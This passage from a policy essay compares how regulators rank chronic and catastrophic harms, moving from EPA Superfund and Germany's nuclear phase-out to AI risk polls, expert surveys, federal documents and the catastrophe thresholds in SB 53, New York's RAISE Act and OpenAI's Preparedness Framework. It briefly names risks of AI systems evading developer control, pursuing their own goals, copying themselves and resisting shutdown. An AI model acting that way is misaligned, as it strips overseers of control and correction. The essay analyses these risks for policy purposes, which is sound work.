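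A court case over a dump in New Hampshire illustrates what the rest of the money could buy. Viscusi and Hamilton quote Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who said the dump was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. Another $9.3 million would have made it safe for them to do so on 245 days a year, but the site was a swamp where no children played.

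These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The EPA used cautious assumptions about exposure, which probably inflated the number of cancers. With average chemical concentrations, a ten-year delay before each cancer and a 3 percent discount rate, the median cost rises to $6.4 billion per cancer. But the cost per cancer excludes other illnesses. Katherine Probst objected in Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate* (2000) that the main danger at many mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean up, is damage to the nervous system from lead. Viscusi and Hamilton's own figures partly support her objection. About 113,000 people lived within a mile of the sites and faced exposure to some chemical above the level at which noncancer effects become a concern. Cleaning up only the sites that cost less than $5 million per cancer would leave out 42,500 of them.

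Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, sought to explain cleanup decisions at 130 sites. They found that political factors and biases in judging risk largely determined how much risk officials were willing to leave behind. The decisions were consistent with the availability heuristic and with anchoring, the habit of staying too close to a starting figure. Officials also gave the same weight to risks to current residents and risks to people who might one day move in.

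The law may explain some of this, since in 1986 Congress told the EPA to prefer permanent remedies that met strict standards. But Hamilton and Viscusi (1999) point out in *How costly is "clean"?* that the EPA itself chose to assume that people would someday live on the sites. In 1995 the agency began to base cleanups on the land's likely future use instead, which made them cheaper. Probst was wary of the change because the cheaper cleanups leave more contamination in place and depend on lasting restrictions on land use. It was still unclear whether the EPA, the states or local governments had to enforce those restrictions.

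### Germany's exchange of accident risk for air pollution

A nuclear phase-out is a more direct choice between accidents and chronic harm than a waste cleanup. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed some of its reactors and scheduled the rest to close. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used power plant operating records to model how the country's plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They concluded that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that deaths from the added air pollution made up most of the cost to society.

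Nobody can identify the individuals who died of that pollution, so the number of deaths has to be estimated, using a model of what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors and research linking pollution to death rates. The benefit of the phase-out is harder still to estimate, because it depends on the yearly chance of a severe reactor accident and the damage it would do. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher than engineers do could defend the policy on expected deaths alone. Others might defend it because they object to imposing even a small risk of losing a region for generations. Without one of these arguments, the government seems to have accepted a steady number of deaths that attracted little notice in exchange for protection against a dreaded accident.

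### From public alarm to an agency's agenda

Public alarm can affect policy long after the news coverage ends if Congress responds with a law. Superfund began with what political scientists call a focusing event, a sudden and widely reported harm that makes a neglected problem hard for politicians to ignore. At Love Canal in New York State, developers had built houses on a former industrial site, and the contamination became national news. Timmins recounts in *The Benefits of Cleaning Superfund Sites* that several such cases in the late 1970s prompted Congress to create the program in 1980.

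Concern can then grow without any new evidence. The economist Timur Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade in *Availability Cascades* (1999). Suppose a woman who knows little about chemicals hears that her neighbors are worried about a dump. She takes their worry as evidence of danger and mentions it to her sister, who now has one more reason to worry. Each conversation and news story also makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely. A neighbor with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Eventually thousands of people may appear to agree, although only a few have looked into the matter.

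News coverage contributes to this by reporting the number of victims but not the number of people exposed. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, gives the example of deaths on all-terrain vehicles, which reporters seldom compare with the number of vehicles in use. Readers can't tell from the deaths alone whether the risk is large.

Once Congress passes a law, the agency has to carry it out whether or not the alarm behind it was justified. In 1987 the EPA administered nine major statutes, many with specific goals and deadlines. According to Morgenstern, Congress didn't accept work on a more serious problem as an excuse for missing them. GAO reports that a 1986 law ordered the EPA to regulate 83 specific contaminants in drinking water. Without formal approval from Congress, the agency could move no more than $1 million between programs, and only within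 the same appropriation. Its operating budget, which excluded Superfund, was no larger in 1991 than in 1979 after adjusting for inflation, so new duties competed with old ones for the same money. No law clearly put the EPA in charge of indoor air pollution.

Established programs also have an advantage in later budget debates. They have staff and outside supporters to defend them, and years of measurements showing why their work matters. Supporters of a new program have little data, partly because nobody has paid to collect it. The same could happen with AI if a law requires reports only on catastrophic risks and officials have no data on other harms.

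Congress had some reason to limit the EPA's discretion, since the agency could have used it to treat industry leniently as well as to follow the science. In Superfund's early years, critics accused EPA officials of using their discretion to reach settlements that favored polluters, and Congress responded with the stricter 1986 law.

The Superfund story fits this account well, but it's only one case, chosen because the alarm led to a law, so it doesn't show how many headline disasters lead to nothing. Viscusi also attributes the support for new safety rules since the 1970s partly to growing wealth, which made people willing to pay more for protection. But he reports signs of a similar bias at the Food and Drug Administration, which regulated 47 percent of a sample of synthetic chemicals and only 34 percent of a sample of natural ones, although the synthetic chemicals were less carcinogenic.

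### Were the EPA's priorities defensible?

The 1987 specialists measured the risk that remained after regulation, so a problem could rank low because the EPA was already controlling it. Morgenstern accepts this explanation for water pollution from factories and cities, where the agency might have to keep spending just to hold the risk down. The explanation fits hazardous waste less well, because in his view it posed a low risk even without a long history of large spending. Some heavily regulated problems also ranked high. The common outdoor air pollutants, such as soot and carbon monoxide, had been a priority since 1970 but were still rated among the most serious problems.

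A large remaining risk also doesn't prove that more money would reduce it. The specialists hadn't studied what could be done about any of the problems. Morgenstern still suspected that the EPA should shift effort toward the neglected ones, because the first steps against a problem, such as research and public information, tend to achieve the most for their cost. This is plausible for radon, since a household that has never heard of it can't decide to test for it. The science board was more careful, advising the EPA to look for the greatest opportunities to reduce risk, not simply the greatest risks.

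The choice of categories may have affected the results too. For *Comparative Risk Analysis*, Hammitt asked 56 people at a 1996 conference on the subject to sort 24 risks into three equal groups. Sixty-four percent put pollution of surface waters in the top group. He reports that the EPA's staff had split this pollution into six kinds, such as farm runoff and oil spills, and placed none of them above the middle. Hammitt saw no principled way to decide how finely to divide a problem. Listing each source separately in a ranking can make a harm that comes from many small sources look trivial.

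The strongest moral objection is that the specialists left out fairness and consent. The science board thought that public fears often reflect ideas of justice that a government has a duty to respect. Probst applied this to Superfund. Viscusi and Hamilton judged a cleanup by the total number of cancers it would prevent, whereas the EPA looked at the danger to the most exposed person. If contaminated water reaches only three houses, the total will be small even if the families inside are in great danger. A government might reasonably protect those families even though they are few.

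Fairness would justify spending more on those families than the number of expected cancers suggests, but it doesn't explain the rest of the EPA's priorities. Many workers have little choice about the chemicals they handle, and their employers receive much of the benefit. Consent and fairness should have put these workers near the top of the list, but the public ranked them in the middle and the EPA made little effort on their behalf.

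There is also some evidence that the public would rank risks differently with more information. After 1987, several dozen states, cities and other bodies carried out their own comparisons, usually with more involvement from interest groups and ordinary citizens. Hammitt reports that people who reviewed and discussed the evidence generally reached rankings quite different from those in opinion polls. The participants weren't a random sample, so most voters might not do the same.

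### Chronic harms that got strong rules

Regulators have acted on some chronic harms. Many kinds of pollution had been increasing for years when Congress passed the main air and water laws in the early 1970s, and most then declined. The government banned lead paint in 1978, and the science board lists lead in children's blood among the problems that led to major federal laws. Cigarette companies agreed to pay close to $250 billion to settle lawsuits by the states, which according to Viscusi encouraged further regulation of tobacco.

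People can even overestimate the risk of a slow harm. In national surveys between 1985 and 1998, Americans on average put a smoker's lifetime chance of lung cancer at 43 to 48 percent, while the government's estimates were between 6 and 13 percent. Lung cancer takes decades to develop and kills smokers one at a time, but years of publicity had made its link to smoking familiar to almost everyone.

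In most of these cases, researchers could measure who had been exposed and by how much. A blood test shows how much lead a child has absorbed, smokers can report how many cigarettes they smoke a day, and monitors record soot and other fine particles in the air. Researchers could then follow people for years and compare the death rates of smokers and nonsmokers, or of cleaner and dirtier cities. The difference between the groups was hard to explain by anything other than the exposure, even though no single death proved the link.

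Measurement alone wasn't enough, however. Radon received little attention, even though households can test for it with an inexpensive detector and the EPA's own specialists ranked it as a serious health risk. It had no manufacturer to sue or factory to inspect, and homeowners had to pay for the repair. Lead and tobacco each had an industry that governments could regulate or lawyers could sue. Lead also had a simple remedy, because companies could make gasoline and paint without it.

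Having someone to sue can lead to stricter regulation of a harm, as asbestos shows. Regulators were lax about asbestos for years, even though the danger was substantial and companies could have reduced it at modest cost. Viscusi credits a wave of lawsuits for the strict rules that followed, which some observers, including Breyer, thought went too far. But lawsuits are an unreliable guide to the size of a harm. After a series of successful suits over silicone breast implants, the Food and Drug Administration responded by suspending their use before it had determined whether they were dangerous.

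Courts and long-term studies tend to produce results only after many people have suffered. To find chronic harms earlier, the science board recommended that the EPA systematically monitor chemicals in the environment and in human tissue, and create a formal process for anticipating hazards that nobody had yet confirmed. The monitoring would have to begin before anyone knew which chemicals were harmful, because researchers can't go back and measure people's past exposure.

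## Where attention to AI risks goes

The EPA's specialists could compare their risk rankings with their agency's spending. AI risk has no single agency or budget, so researchers have looked for signs of attention in opinion polls, expert surveys, research papers and government documents. The results differ between groups, so evidence that lawmakers neglect a harm is only weak evidence that voters do.

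### Do extinction stories reduce concern about present harms?

If dramatic scenarios distract the public, people who have just read about human extinction should care less about the harms AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June.

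Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

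The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table compares how people who saw those headlines and the control group rated immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
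| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first of these six effects, an increase, remained statistically significant after adjustment for the number of tests. The drop of 0.42 in perceived impact narrowly missed significance. It is the only hint of distraction: a biased hiring system may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of the world. The drop didn't recur in the third experiment, which was the largest.

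Participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harms could end humanity. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, since it limits how much higher participants could rate existential harms, but the result is also consistent with the numbing described earlier, in which concern fails to grow with the number of victims.

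These experiments are good evidence against a simple form of the distraction claim, in which hearing about extinction makes people dismiss other harms. They are weaker evidence about attention over time, because participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas news coverage lasts for years. The questions also reminded everyone of the immediate harms. Finally, a rating scale lets people report more concern about every risk at once, whereas voters choosing between candidates and readers with limited time have to prioritize.

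### American opinion in 2026

Public worry about extinction was much more prominent in 2026 than when Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments. In September, 73 percent of respondents to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans worried much more about people using AI to hurt one another.

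Other polls found the same mixture. In an October survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. A majority also considered limiting environmental harm highly important. Earlier in the year, Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that most people expected AI to put their personal information at risk.

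Concern about jobs has grown alongside concern about survival. In June, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026, with smaller increases in every older age group. If fear of extinction were displacing ordinary worries, these figures should have fallen or stalled. They might have risen faster without the talk of extinction, but the polls provide no evidence of that.

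Like the Oregon students, people answering a poll may exaggerate a danger because somebody has just mentioned it. The headline questions in these surveys also cover familiar topics, such as jobs, privacy and human control, and don't measure whether respondents have considered a fatal error in hospital dosing software or a slow loss of skill among radiologists. The public evidently cares about present harms and about job losses, which are closer to a slow trend. It is still unclear whether people overlook medium-sized failures that haven't happened yet.

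### What experts expect and what worries them

The survey of 272 AI experts by Saeri and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to learn how specialists compare AI risks. It ran in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The experts came from 37 countries, but mostly from Europe and North America. Only nine said they worked for a leading AI company.

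The experts judged each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations continue their existing practices and add no new safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 for the five risks with the highest average severity. A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to society.

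| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems whose skills at deception, hacking or weapons design could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. These chances can't simply be added together, because one disaster could belong to several categories.

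There are reasons to doubt these high probabilities. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert estimated severity only for risks in their own specialties. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good records. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 percent, though for a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. The two scenarios are also vague. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have pictured a few technical standards and another a strict licensing law.

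In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks from the full list that most concerned them. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 percent of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5 percent. Disinformation, the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities each drew about 22 percent.

The most striking difference between the two rankings was for overreliance and unsafe use, which came 20th by severity but 8th by concern. This category includes people who become emotionally dependent on a chatbot and people who trust AI in a medical emergency when they shouldn't. The gap could mean that experts know such harms matter but official measures of severity don't capture them, or that people outside the specialty exaggerate a problem they often read about.

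Saeri and colleagues mention both possibilities, and the survey's design gives some support to each. Only the 111 experts who claimed expertise in overreliance could rate its severity, while the concern ranking included everyone surveyed. None of the severity scale's ten categories of harm fits loneliness or emotional dependence well, so an expert who thought these were the main harms from chatbots would have had trouble expressing that in a severity rating.

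Ranks can also make a small difference look large. The average severity of the five top risks ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so a tiny change in the ratings can drop a risk several places. Anyone could investigate the gap by using the public survey data to compare how often the 111 specialists and the other experts chose overreliance among their top concerns. If the specialists chose it just as often, exaggeration by outsiders would be a poor explanation.

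Whatever its cause, the gap counts against the claim that experts neglect gradual, dispersed harms, because they were more concerned about overreliance than its severity rating would suggest. That doesn't mean they do enough about it, since an expert can name overreliance as a top worry while working only on cyberattacks.

The number of experts in each specialty may better indicate where their effort goes. In this group, 163 claimed expertise in transparency, 120 in dangerous capabilities and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, but only 66 in inequality and unemployment and 34 in environmental harm. The experts thought that each of the last two would still carry more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe after pragmatic mitigations. This suggests neglect, but the sample was not random and may have missed relevant experts, such as labor economists who study automation but don't appear on lists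 of AI risk experts.

### What companies and universities publish

Published papers are a more direct measure of effort. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they split the credit among those institutions.

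On this measure, about 67 company papers (4 percent of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6 percent of the universities' output) dealt with these topics. The companies published the equivalent of nine papers on medicine, nine on finance, eight on misinformation, and only six on persuasion, addictive design, flattery of users and related behavior. No company or university paper in this last group covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, although families were already suing the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to teenagers. Only four papers in the collection examined the moderation and filtering systems that companies use to keep their products safe.

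The 4 percent figure somewhat exaggerates the gap because its denominator includes every paper on generative AI, most of which had nothing to do with risk. Only about 16 percent of company papers concerned safety or reliability. A keyword search also misses papers that use other words, such as a study of lonely teenagers that never mentions addiction. And a company may study how its products affect customers without publishing the results.

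This last possibility is one of Strauss and colleagues' concerns. Companies can see how millions of people use their systems, but they have little reason to publish findings that could hurt sales or help someone suing them. Outside researchers have fewer conflicts of interest but can't get the data. As a result, researchers know more about how models behave in the laboratory than about the effects of long-term use, where cumulative harms would appear.

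Strauss and colleagues also blame what they call an "ideology" of existential risk, which they say led companies to treat the model itself as the source of danger and to overlook how people use it. Their counts can't separate this influence from commercial motives. A company that wanted to avoid lawsuits would publish little on addictive chatbots even if nobody there worried about extinction. The companies publish a lot on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, but this isn't a good measure of their interest in catastrophe because Strauss and colleagues' definition of alignment includes the training that makes ordinary chatbots more helpful.

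Their counts therefore support the claim that published research neglected harms from everyday use, at least until early 2025, but they don't show that work on catastrophes caused this neglect.

### What governments write about

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 federal policy documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills that never passed, executive orders and agency guidance. They used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether each document mentioned each of the same 24 risks that the experts had rated, and whether it set out detailed measures against that risk, which usually took at least a paragraph. The table shows some of the results.

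| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Unreliable AI performance | 261 | 71 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 24 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
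| Power centralization | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Interactions between AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

Dramatic scenarios do not seem to dominate federal policy. The risk of AI systems pursuing their own goals, which is behind most stories of AI takeover, appears in only 38 documents, fewer than half as many as overreliance. Lawmakers gave more attention to dangerous capabilities, but still less than to privacy or unreliable performance.

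Like the EPA in 1987, the federal government seems to have given little attention both to gradual harms and to some possible catastrophes. Among the least covered risks, inequality, poorer jobs and the devaluation of human effort (including falling demand for human art and writing) are mostly slow trends, while failures among interacting AI agents could be medium-sized or catastrophic. Power centralization was among the experts' top five risks by both severity and concern, but only one federal document described detailed measures against it.

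The documents' priorities also differ from the public's. About eight in ten Americans want the government to protect workers from AI, but only about one document in twenty mentions inequality or the quality of jobs. Hung and colleagues suggest that documents concentrate on risks with an established regulatory category, such as privacy and security. Harms that are indirect, cumulative, or not clearly anyone's responsibility get the least coverage. The EPA neglected radon for similar reasons.

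Documents also tend to leave out some sectors where medium-sized failures could occur. The experts considered finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but only 93 of the documents mention it, while 415 mention national security.

These counts have serious limits, however. The archive behind them leaves out general laws that don't mention AI, and banks and hospitals are already subject to many of these. Labor and competition laws could also apply to some of the harms near the bottom of the table. A minor bill that died in committee counts as much as an executive order. The categories describe types of risk, not levels of severity. A document on cyberattacks might concern a $5 million theft or a national blackout, so the table can't directly show how much attention goes to middle-severity harms.

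The AI model's judgments are another source of error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which produced the classifications, warns that the model sometimes marks a document as covering a risk merely because it uses governance language. The initiative's *AI Governance Map* cautions against relying on the high count for "governance failure" because the model misinterpreted that category, so the table omits it. The table also omits fraud and weapons because their definitions appear to be swapped in Hung and colleagues' appendix.

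Still, similar gaps appear in other samples. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's larger collection of about 1,000 documents, most of them also American, the least covered risks are the same: AI welfare, interactions between agents, the devaluation of human effort, power centralization and environmental harm. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments on how well they address 29 categories of risk, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. The average score was 0.64, and economic and societal risks were almost entirely unaddressed.

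Lawmakers therefore seem to differ from the public. The documents provide fairly consistent evidence that AI policy underweights slow social and economic harms, even if older laws fill some of the gap. They provide little evidence that fear of AI takeover causes this underweighting.

### Does worry about extinction crowd out other work?

The claim that one concern takes attention from another became common in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* recounts a *Nature* editorial from that year that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explained how one concern might displace another.

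Richards and colleagues expect that if extinction becomes a global priority, it will take time and money from problems such as surveillance, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They argue that a legislature can pass only so many laws in a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and money spent on one project can't go to another. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to settle on a few topics.

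They add that a rule written with extinction in mind can make other problems worse. Limits on the public release of AI models might help prevent a dangerous system from spreading beyond human control, but they could also make it harder for outsiders to inspect models and could protect large companies from competition. This second argument doesn't depend on scarce attention, because even a legislature with unlimited time would face this trade-off.

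Scarcity alone doesn't show that crowding out happens. Suppose a foundation decides to spend $4 million of its $20 million annual budget on preventing human extinction. The money might come from its grants on algorithmic bias, but it could just as easily come from its malaria work or a new donor. Concern about extinction could even bring attention to other harms, if a senator who first hears about AI through a story about extinction goes on to ask about fraud and jobs. Richards and colleagues themselves grant that talk of rogue AI draws policymakers' attention to AI safety, though they worry that it may backfire.

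Events after the extinction statement of May 2023 mostly do not show the predicted loss of attention to other AI harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. Google searches for critics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru and terms such as "algorithmic bias" generally held steady or rose after the surge in coverage of extinction risk that spring.

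The limited evidence on funding supports the same conclusion. The Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants in 2023 to groups that work on present harms, including the Algorithmic Justice League, and that November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for such work. But grants can take months to approve, so funders may have made some of these decisions too early for them to reflect a change in priorities. A few announcements also can't show how funders as a whole divide their money.

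The clearest example on the other side is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with topics related to existential risk. The organizers said that existing domestic and international bodies were better placed to handle bias, misinformation and job losses. That division of labor is sensible if those bodies do the work, but otherwise the summit's choice of topics looks more like existential risk crowding out attention to these other harms.

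*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim is simply untrue. The experiments measured opinions, whereas Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned with laws, research and funding. The record since 2023 doesn't settle the question either, because it has no comparison group. ChatGPT had made every AI topic more prominent, so attention to present harms could have grown, but by less than it would have without the talk of extinction.

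Better evidence would come from institutions that have to divide a fixed amount of money or time. Researchers could track grants from foundations with stable budgets, a government AI institute's staff hours or a congressional committee's hearings before and after a surge of concern about extinction. They would need to record what each institution cut as well as what it added. To study the public, they could have people read about extinction and, a month later, ask them to divide $100 among several AI risks.

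Another possible test of the distraction claim is to compare American liberals and conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. If the claim is right, concern about bias, fraud and jobs should have weakened among liberals relative to conservatives over the same years. This comparison wouldn't be conclusive, since the two groups also follow different news and reacted to a change of president. But a large relative drop among liberals would be the first good evidence that fear of extinction distracts the public.

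## How laws and company safety frameworks draw the line at catastrophe

Hung and colleagues could count the federal documents that mention a risk, but they could not tell how severe a harm each one addressed. Some newer rules state the severity. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on the most advanced AI models. Leading AI companies also publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. The wording of these laws and frameworks largely determines which harms a developer has to plan for.

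### California's SB 53

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, California legislators passed SB 53 in September 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the bill's approach "very light-touch". A company must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks if it had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It must also summarize its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. The company chooses its own safety standards and doesn't have to write about harms outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

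That definition, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the model to "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. A fall in share prices doesn't count. Both thresholds are well within the middle range of severity, so on their own they would bring many middle-severity harms under the law, but two other clauses exclude most of them.

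The first requires all the damage to arise "from a single incident". The law doesn't define what counts as a single incident, so a prosecutor could treat a month of automated hacking as one incident while the developer argues that it was thousands of small ones. Injuries that build up through separate conversations with different users would be very hard to describe as a single incident.

Under the second clause, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft.

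This leaves out ordinary accidents of any size. Suppose the AI system that controls the city's water supply in the earlier example runs on a frontier model, misreads a sensor and fatally poisons 2,000 people. A human operator who made the same mistake might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, which isn't on the list. Unless the model had escaped somebody's control, SB 53 wouldn't classify the risk of such a failure as catastrophic, even though it would kill 40 times as many people as the threshold requires.

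Companies must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Their threshold is much lower, and a single injury is enough if it results from a loss of control over a frontier model or the theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. But these incidents have the same kinds of cause as the catastrophes, so injuries from a chatbot that stayed under its developer's control wouldn't normally qualify. The Assembly committee notes that late amendments limited some categories to incidents that do actual harm, so a theft of weights that injures nobody doesn't qualify either.

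The threshold for catastrophic risk may not be corrected quickly as experience accumulates. Each year a state agency will recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its task doesn't include reviewing the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies California's definition almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). In November, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)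 reports.

The bill that New York legislators first passed, in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law lowers that number, although the law firm Fisher Phillips considers it narrower and less punitive overall. The text published by the New York State Senate gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also directs a new state office to publish a yearly report, starting in 2028, that can recommend changes to any part of the law, including the threshold.

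The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, sets no death threshold. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach, or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because reach can be enough, a small injury repeated across millions of users could count as a systemic risk.

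In practice the EU's focus is narrower. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the act. Developers who follow it must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom to decide which ones they identify. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example company framework based mainly on the Code and described the framework's aim as addressing "potential catastrophic risks". Companies that read the Code in the same way will probably concentrate on the four named risks.

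### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold than either state. It counts a harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The low ends of these ranges are at least 40 times SB 53's threshold for victims and 200 times its threshold for property damage.

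OpenAI's framework also makes it harder for purely financial harm to qualify. Its thresholds of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage imply about $100 million per death, while SB 53's imply $20 million per victim. US agencies have valued a life at roughly $13 million when judging safety rules. By that measure, a fraud would have to be several times worse than a deadly accident before OpenAI treated the two as equally severe.

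A capability has to meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it closely, with tests before each major release and safeguards once a model reaches a set level:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the threshold.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
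- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Three areas currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that speed up AI research. OpenAI also studies some other areas, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, but tracks them less closely.

The fifth criterion does the most to exclude gradual harm. It makes sense because a company can correct a slow problem after seeing the first signs but can't recall a pathogen. This reasoning assumes that somebody is looking for those signs and that the company will act on them. It also works badly for harm that is both slow and hard to undo. If a generation of radiologists never learns to read scans unaided, few people will be left to teach the next one. Such a loss might count as irremediable, but it would probably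 fail the tests for severity and measurability.

Requiring all five criteria also worries people mainly concerned with catastrophe. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers already identified. A danger nobody has thought of can't meet the first criterion. The framework could therefore miss an unprecedented catastrophe as well as a familiar harm that builds up slowly, as the EPA did in 1987.

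### Four invented cases

The table applies both definitions to four invented cases. New York's results would be the same as California's.

| Case | SB 53 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital software built on a frontier model causes 30 fatal overdoses in one night | Excluded: too few victims, and the accident isn't on the list of conduct | Excluded: far fewer than thousands of deaths |
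| Criminals use a model to defraud 400,000 people of $3 billion | Excluded: many separate thefts, and humans directed the model | Excluded: far less than hundreds of billions of dollars |
| A chatbot's conduct contributes to 300 deaths over two years | Excluded: no single incident, and the conduct isn't on the list | Excluded: fewer than thousands of deaths, and OpenAI could change the chatbot |
| A group uses a model's expert-level help to release a pathogen that kills 5,000 people | Covered | Covered |

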